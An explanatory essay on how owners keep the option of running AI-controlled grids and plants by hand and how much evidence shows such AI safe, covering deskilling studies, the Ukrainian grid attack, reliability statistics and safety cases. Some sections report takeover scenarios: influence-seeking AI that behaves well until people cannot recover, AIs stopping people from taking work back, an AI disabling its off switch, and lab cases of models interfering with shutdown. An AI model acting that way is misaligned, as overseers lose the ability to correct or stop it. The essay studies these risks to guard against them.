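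The most direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of how well doctors in four Polish centres did without the AI once they were used to it. The study compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

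The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop. The range of statistical uncertainty is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises caution for such reasons.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

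| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before they had it. But the trial can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the statistical range extends down to a rate of about 23 per cent, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

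The Norwegian trial had the stronger design, because it followed each doctor through all three phases. The studies may also have measured slightly different things. The Polish doctors used AI routinely and sometimes worked without it, whereas the Norwegians no longer had it at all and may have gone back to searching for themselves. If so, the Polish result would reflect a habit of relying on the AI more than a loss of skill. Neither study covers what happens after ten years, or to people who never learned to work without AI.

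### The Ukrainian grid attack

On 23 December 2015, staff at three Ukrainian electricity companies lost control of their computers. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's team for industrial control systems, describes how attackers logged in with stolen credentials and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. Operators could see this on their screens but could not use their keyboards or mice. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers were people working remotely, with no known use of AI.

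The attackers also tried to slow the recovery by erasing computers, cutting the backup power to some data centres, and ruining the devices that carried commands to the substations. The companies had to replace those devices. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the companies switched to manual operation and restored supply after several hours. One company had 30 substations disconnected for three hours.

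None of the companies had a plan for control systems that worked against them. ICS-CERT says their "experience with manual operation" let them recover quickly, but warns that infrastructure in the United States generally relies more on automation. Its account comes mainly from interviews with staff because the US team could not examine the technical evidence independently.

The Ukrainian companies had advantages that the owner of a heavily loaded, AI-run line would lack. They distributed power locally, so their main task was to close breakers, after which the network could run. Nothing suggests that it depended on the automation to stay within its limits. Manual operation restored the supply long before the companies had their normal systems back, and they were still running with restrictions more than two months later.

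### Could people lose the option everywhere at once?

*What failure looks like* (2019), by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, applies the worry to society as a whole. It argues that training rewards AI systems for performing well, and that a system seeking influence would perform well to gain it. Such systems would be useful and behave properly while people handed them more and more work. At some point society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together.

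From then on, Christiano argues, influence-seeking systems would have less reason to behave as intended. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might make a few systems fail, and the disruption would push others further from their training conditions. Frightened people would make mistakes too. He thinks unaided humans could hardly withstand this without a large effort beforehand to reduce their dependence on the systems, which "might itself be very expensive".

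In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take work back from a vast number of AIs. People would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he adds that systems run by many fast, expert AIs may become hard for people to understand, particularly if AI also takes over the work of understanding them.

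The evidence for the argument's premises is uneven. Growing dependence is plausible, since the overloaded line shows how it can happen without anyone choosing it. But studies of doctors have found different rates of skill loss, and nobody has measured dependence across a whole economy.

There is also some evidence of correlated failure. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and one faulty update can reach thousands of machines. But two models choosing the same wrong exam answer is very different from power, water and transport controllers all failing in the same hour. The controllers would have to share a model or supplier, be hit by the same shock, or disrupt one another.

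Influence-seeking is the most speculative premise, and Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce it. In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so might police one another. Another replied that these systems might expect to gain more from the chaos than from the existing order. Christiano also commented that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. The accidental version of the failure doesn't require influence-seeking, because controllers with no aims of their own can also fail together.

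The word "recover" may matter most. An economy that can't run at full output without AI might still keep hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries going by hand while engineers repair the rest. Christiano's conclusion holds only if people can't keep even those services going until the repairs are finished, or if AI systems prevent the repairs. In Ukraine people restored service by hand within hours, but only three local companies were affected and the country's other systems still worked.

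### When would an AI allow itself to be switched off?

Most of today's controllers, such as one that reads tank levels and moves valves, don't represent their own off switch, so they have no reason to protect it. A more capable agent might have a reason, since it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would do better by leaving the switch alone.

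In their game, the AI has an action in mind but isn't sure how much it is worth to the human. Call that value U. The AI can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human can either allow the action or press the switch. Shutdown is worth zero. The AI wants whatever is best for the human, so its incentive to wait is:

average of (U × chance that the human allows the action) − the larger of (average U) and 0

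Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one costs 20.

| How sure the AI is that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who is always right | Value of waiting for a human who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

An AI that is 70 per cent sure its action is good gains a lot by waiting for a human's decision, even if the human is fallible, because the human will usually stop a bad action. At 99 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if the human is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch. They prove that waiting is never worse if the human is perfectly rational, and strictly better if the AI also thinks the action could be either good or bad.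 *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about the balance between the AI's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

The result also depends on other assumptions. The AI must be trying to serve the human, which an owner who wants to switch it off may doubt. The game must be played only once, and the human's decision must be the AI's only source of information. With another source, the AI might disable the switch, learn more and decide for itself. Designers can't just make the AI doubt everything, since an AI with too little confidence in its judgement is of little use. In laboratory tests, some current language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, at rates that depend heavily on the model and its instructions.

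Dependence on the AI also changes the game. Suppose shutdown would now cause a loss of 30 because customers would lose power. Even the bad action would cause a loss of only 20, so a sensible human would never press the switch. The AI would then gain nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and it would do better to act at once if the human might press the switch by mistake. An owner who keeps the loss from shutdown small therefore also preserves the AI's reason to allow it.

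### What keeps the option real?

Drills are the cheapest measure. Casner's results suggest that operators should practise working out the plant's condition without the AI's displays, as well as moving the controls. Some simulator drills should come without notice, because surprise contributed to the crew's failure on Flight 447. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of the US alert, recommends rehearsing plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. For an AI, such a drill would begin by cutting its command links. E-ISAC and SANS also advise owners to consider how many spare devices they would need to regain communication and control.

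Planned periods without the AI test the real equipment and show whether the staff can keep the plant within its limits. They carry some risk, so an owner would start when load is low. But managing an easy night at 600 megawatts is little evidence that the crew could manage a peak of 950, which they have to practise in a simulator. *Flying the Needles* suggests moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul fleets, and a utility could similarly rotate operators through sites where staff still do more by hand.

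A staffing floor, the minimum number of qualified people on duty, should count only those who have recently run the system manually. Suppose an attack opens breakers at 50 substations and each takes a crew half an hour, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in 2.5 hours and two crews in 12.5 hours. Neighbouring companies could share a reserve of trained people, but in a regional emergency they would all need it at once.

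To illustrate the costs with invented figures, suppose the AI on the heavily loaded line saves its owner $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

| Measure | What it involves | Yearly cost | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned periods without the AI | Five crews each work one eight-hour shift a quarter without it | $67,000 | 2% |
| Staffing floor | One more operator on duty at all times, which takes about five salaries of $100,000 | $500,000 | 14% |
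| Spare margin | The line carries 150 MW less for 500 peak hours, and replacement power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour | $1,500,000 | 41% |

Together the three measures use up more than half the saving. Margin is the most expensive, but the owner could partly replace it by paying large customers to accept disconnection at short notice, or by installing a fallback controller that can run the line safely at 90 per cent. The controller would reduce the load that has to be disconnected from 150 megawatts to 50.

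An owner who pays for these measures will have higher costs than a competitor who doesn't, and may see no benefit for years. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by making the measures compulsory, much as NERC already requires certified people at real-time desks. The measures are easiest to introduce when the AI is installed, while the line still has spare capacity and the operators who ran it by hand still work there.

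## How much evidence would show that such a system is safe?

For the most dangerous systems, no accident-free record could be long enough to show that an AI is safe before it takes control of part of a grid or a plant. Engineers therefore add simulation, mathematical proof, gradual introduction and separate protection, each of which supports a narrower claim.

### The limit of testing

Suppose a controller fails r times an hour on average. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is:

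e^(−rn)

If it has run that long without failing, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. Since e^(−3) is about 5 per cent:

r ≤ 3 ÷ n

A thousand failure-free hours show only that the controller fails less often than about once every 333 hours. The target for critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

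In 1993 two papers examined whether anything could shorten the testing time. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

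They also tried extrapolation. Programmers usually test a program, fix the fault that made it fail and test it again, so the failure rate falls in steps. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and about one in 1,300 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the last, and testing ten inputs a second, it would take about 340,000 years to find the 23rd. Running several versions and taking a vote doesn't help, because showing that they hardly ever fail together would take just as long.

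Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of another t hours without one is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that the system will run for another 1,000 without failing is one half, and the chance that it will run for another year is about 10 per cent. An observer can be more confident only by starting with a stronger belief, which needs its own evidence. A good record with earlier products provides little of that evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next.

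Littlewood and Strigini point out that the aircraft target is not absurdly strict. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, each system that meets the target still has about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure.

### One grid, many cars

A fleet accumulates experience much faster than a single machine. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would need about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover that distance in 22 months. These miles still count as evidence, though they are not fully independent, because a blackout or a bad update can affect every car in a city.

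A country has one national grid, which runs for 8,760 hours a year, but most of those hours are uneventful and reveal little about how the AI handles serious disturbances. If there are five such disturbances a year, and the owner wants to show that the AI mishandles fewer than one in 100, the AI must handle 300 without a mistake, which would take 60 years. By then the owner would have replaced most of the grid, so the early results would come from a network that no longer existed. A neighbouring country's experience helps only partly, because its lines, power stations and rules differ. The owner also cannot cause blackouts to test the AI, whereas a car maker can crash cars on a test track.

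Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. A program that plans tomorrow's power reserves is closer to this case than a flight computer is. But simulating a day on a grid takes far longer than a tenth of a second, and engineers also need a way to determine whether each decision was right.

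### Simulation and digital twins

Computers have become much faster and cheaper since 1993, so simulated tests can now be enormously long. Littlewood and Strigini accept this as real progress in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their 1993 paper. The doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks each result as safe or unsafe is correct.

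If an AI completes three million simulated hours without a failure, its failure rate within the simulator is below one in a million hours. But the simulator might omit a sticking valve that occurs once in 10,000 hours at the real plant. If the AI handles that fault badly one time in ten, the real failure rate is at least one in 100,000 hours, ten times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. Another three billion hours in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem, because the valve never sticks there.

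A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep up to date with measurements from the real plant. The measurements correct errors that build up as the plant changes, such as when a pump loses some of its power, but they give little information about conditions the plant has not yet operated under, so a twin that matches ten years of normal operation may be badly wrong about a voltage collapse.

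Simulation is most useful for finding faults, because one realistic failure is enough to reject a controller. It also lets engineers study rare events without waiting for them. If a severe storm comes once in ten years and the AI fails in 2 per cent of 10,000 simulated storms, the estimate is one storm failure in 500 years. Both numbers can be wrong, but engineers can check the storm frequency against weather records and the failure rate against any real storms the grid has been through.

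### Proofs about neural networks

Testing covers one input at a time, while formal verification can cover every input in a stated range. A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, that multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add the results. In many networks, each neuron then replaces a negative result with zero. The usual verification method carries upper and lower bounds on these values through the network.

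Here is a network with two neurons, A and B, that controls a pump filling a tank:

A = 10 − level, or 0 if that is negative

B = level − 6, or 0 if that is negative

pump speed = 20A + 10B per cent

The engineers want to prove that the pump never exceeds 65 per cent of full speed while the level is between 8 and 9 metres. In that range, A lies between 1 and 2, and B between 2 and 3. The speed is therefore at most:

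20 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 70 per cent

That doesn't prove the property, although the property is true. The calculation combined the highest A with the highest B, which can't occur together because A falls as B rises. The real speed never exceeds 60 per cent. If the engineers cut the range into four 25-centimetre pieces and repeat the calculation for each, the highest bound drops to 62.5 per cent, and the proof succeeds.

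The proof does not cover levels above 10 metres, where A stays at zero while B keeps growing. The pump therefore speeds up as the tank gets fuller, from 40 per cent at 10 metres to 60 per cent at 12. The proof was correct, but an owner who took it to mean the controller was safe could have a flood.

To prove limits on the water level as well as the pump speed, engineers have to prove a closed-loop property, one that covers the controller and the plant together. Suppose the pump at full speed adds a metre in each step and the town draws 0.55 metres. With the rough speed bounds of 40 to 70 per cent, a level between 8 and 9 metres could be anywhere from 7.85 to 9.15 after one step. The calculated range has grown, even though the real one has shrunk to between 8.05 and 8.95. Over many steps, this growth makes the bounds useless. But with the four smaller pieces, the next level always falls between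 8 and 9, so the same argument applies to every later step. The engineers have then proved that the level stays in that range forever, provided the town does draw 0.55 metres a step.

Cutting up the range takes much more computation as quantities are added. If a plant has 12 quantities and the range of each is cut into four pieces, there are about 17 million combinations to check. Modern tools need fewer pieces because they compute tighter bounds by tracking how the neurons vary together.

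Two yearly competitions compare such tools. VNN-COMP tests networks on their own. By 2023 it had included an image-recognition network with about 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), though the property to be proved covered only small changes to a picture. ARCH-COMP has a category for neural controllers in a closed loop, where the standard problems up to 2024 used much smaller networks. In one, a controller with five layers of 20 neurons had to keep a car at a safe distance behind a braking car for five seconds. In another, a controller with three layers of 64 neurons had to bring a small drone to a set height within five seconds. These proofs are useful for small controllers, but the problems are much simpler than verifying a national grid or a language model, whose inputs include any text that somebody might write.

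Littlewood and Strigini cautioned that any such proof can contain an error, and that it concerns a formal description of the system rather than the system itself. Looking back in 2011, they complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

### From shadow running to control

Owners can also gather evidence at the real plant by giving the AI control in stages. In shadow running, the AI receives live measurements and calculates commands, but the staff still control the plant. Engineers compare the AI's commands with the staff's. This tests the AI on real data at almost no risk, but the AI never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

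Suppose an AI's command would leave a tank 1 centimetre off target after an hour, and the error would then grow by 20 per cent every hour as the tank moved further from familiar conditions. In shadow running, the staff bring the tank back to target every hour, so the error stays at 1 centimetre. With the AI in control, it would reach about 66 centimetres after a day.

The second stage, advice, shows whether the staff can understand and use the AI's recommendations. Rejected recommendations are the most informative, because they show what the AI would have done alone. Accepted ones are weaker evidence, because people tend to accept what a machine recommends.

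In the third stage, bounded control, the AI acts by itself within narrow limits. This is the first stage in which its errors feed back into its next decisions. The owner can widen the limits as the record grows, although success within narrow limits is weak evidence of how the AI will behave beyond them. Dai and colleagues would give an AI more autonomy only when each property that makes it trustworthy, such as the ability to recover from a fault, has a measurable signal, a planned response and a person responsible for acting on it.

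The plant at Yokkaichi went through similar stages. Its AI first operated the valves for 35 days, or 840 hours. If nothing dangerous happened in that time, the trial shows only that the rate of dangerous failures is below one in 280 hours. If the AI has also run without a dangerous failure since April 2022, the record is now about 40,000 hours and the upper limit on the rate is about one in 13,000 hours, or one every 18 months. That may well be good enough for a column with separate safety equipment, but it would be far from enough if the AI were the only protection.

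### IEC 61508 and its targets

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with two ranges of target failure rates. One range applies to equipment that has to act at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, and the other applies to equipment that acts more often or all the time.

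| Level | Failures when called on | Failures per hour of frequent or continuous use | Failure-free running needed to show the weakest hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,400 years |
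| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 34,000 years |

The last column comes from the 3 ÷ n rule and is not a requirement of the standard. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while accepting that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. For software, the standard relies mainly on good practices such as detailed specifications, reviews and systematic tests, which become stricter at higher levels. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the experts who used the standard still did not agree on what claims about failure rate those practices justified.

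Even this approach works poorly for a learned controller. Its designers set a goal and supply data, but nobody specifies what it should do in each situation, so reviewers have nothing to check its behavior against. In ordinary software, engineers can check that their tests have run every branch of the code. A neural network performs much the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can run all of its code and show almost nothing. Reviewers also can't identify which part of the network handles a particular problem, such as a stuck valve.

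### TR 5469 and TS 22440

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun to fill the gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report that describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It sorts AI in two ways. The text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted unchanged, defines three classes of technology:

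- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover it only partly, but extra methods can supply the rest.
- Class III: no known methods are sufficient.

One product can contain components of several classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

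The other scale classifies how the AI is used. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function itself, such as an emergency shutdown. At level B, engineers use it only while developing that function. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, it is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function. Level D is the only level at which TR 5469 allows for a model that keeps learning during operation. An AI that runs a pump protected by an independent switch would normally be at level C, because a bad command makes the switch act.

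A technical specification, TS 22440, is being developed in three parts. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain the requirements. Its subjects include using non-AI safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for that part. Part 2 will give guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Al-Refai and colleagues want a broader, common scheme of graded certification for AI agents, like those in aviation and the car industry, with stricter evidence required where failure would do more harm.

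### A safety case for a pump

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from a precise claim. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a claim has to state which ones it covers.

Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a water tank, and an overflow would flood the building below. A float switch near the top cuts the pump's power if the water reaches it. The owner claims the building will flood no more than once in 1,000 years.

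| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The AI lets the water reach the switch no more than once a year | Three years of operation in which it never happened | A retrained model or a change in demand |
| The switch fails no more than once in 1,000 times | 3,000 tests without a failure | Corrosion that the tests did not reproduce |
| The switch acts early enough | A calculation from the pump's maximum flow, and a trial with a full tank | A more powerful pump |
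| Nothing disables both at once | Separate sensors and wiring, and no network connection to the switch | A technician who bypasses the switch while updating the AI |

If all four claims are true, the building floods at most:

1 a year × 1/1,000 = once in 1,000 years

The owner would need 3,000 years without a flood to show the same thing from the AI's record alone. With the switch, the owner needs only three years of the AI's record and 3,000 tests of the switch, which a test rig can finish in 50 hours at one test a minute. The proof is now feasible because most of the claim depends on a device simple enough to test thoroughly.

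The result is less certain than it looks. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the point that nobody can be sure such claims are true. Suppose the engineers are 99 per cent sure about the switch, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it has corroded and will never work. The overall chance that it fails when needed is then:

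0.99 × 1/1,000 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.1 per cent

That means a flood about once in 91 years. The remaining doubt contributes ten times as much risk as the failure rate the engineers measured, so they would do better to inspect the switch for corrosion than to run another 3,000 tests.

### What the switch leaves unproved

The switch protects only against overflow. The AI could also let the tank run dry and leave the town without water, so the owner needs a separate safety argument for that failure. The argument for the switch also depends on how often the AI overfills the tank. If a change in demand makes this happen ten times a year, the expected interval between floods drops from 1,000 years to 100, even though the switch is no less reliable. The owner should therefore count how often the switch acts and treat a rise as a warning, even if the switch works every time.

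Littlewood and Strigini favoured separate, simple safety systems in 1993, partly because engineers can evaluate them more easily. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it by other means. By 2011 they were discouraged to find requirements growing stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in ten million for the previous design.

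The approach works best where there is a safe state. A stopped pump is safe for a while, but in a power grid the equivalent of the float switch disconnects customers, which is a harm. A grid's safety case can cite protective relays as evidence that equipment will survive and that a blackout will stay within one region. To claim that the power will stay on, the owner still needs evidence about the AI, its fallback and the spare capacity around them.

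### What an update does to earlier evidence

Strictly speaking, a test record is evidence only about the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a faulty fix can make a program worse by any amount, so only a long new run without failure can restore full confidence, even after a one-line repair. They cited data from large software systems in which fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining is usually a bigger change than a repair, since it can alter every number in the network.

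If an owner retrains an AI once a month, each version runs for at most about 730 hours. That is too short to show that a version's failure rate is below about one in 240 hours, even if the AI has been in service for ten years.

The earlier versions do provide some evidence about the updating process. Suppose 24 monthly updates have all been safe. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has always succeeded, the chance that the next is also safe is 25 in 26. That sounds reassuring, but the chance that the next 12 are all safe is:

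25/26 × 26/27 × … × 36/37 = 25/37 ≈ 68 per cent

So the chance of at least one bad update in the coming year is about one in three. This estimate assumes we know nothing else, and checks before each release should lower the chance.

How much work an update causes depends on the kind of evidence. A computer can repeat simulated tests and formal proofs overnight, although an old proof may fail for the new network even if the property is still true. Shadow running happens in real time, so an owner who needs to see how the AI performs in winter has to wait for one. In the pump's safety case, only the claim about how often the AI overfills the tank needs new evidence, because the update doesn't change the switch.

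Leaving the model unchanged preserves its record, but the record can become out of date. CISA warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, so evidence from three years ago may not apply to the plant today. An owner therefore has to choose between a model with a long record under old conditions and one with a short record under present conditions. One compromise is to update less often and first run each new version in shadow, while the old version stays in control. After the switch, the old version stays ready to take back over until the new one has a record of its own.
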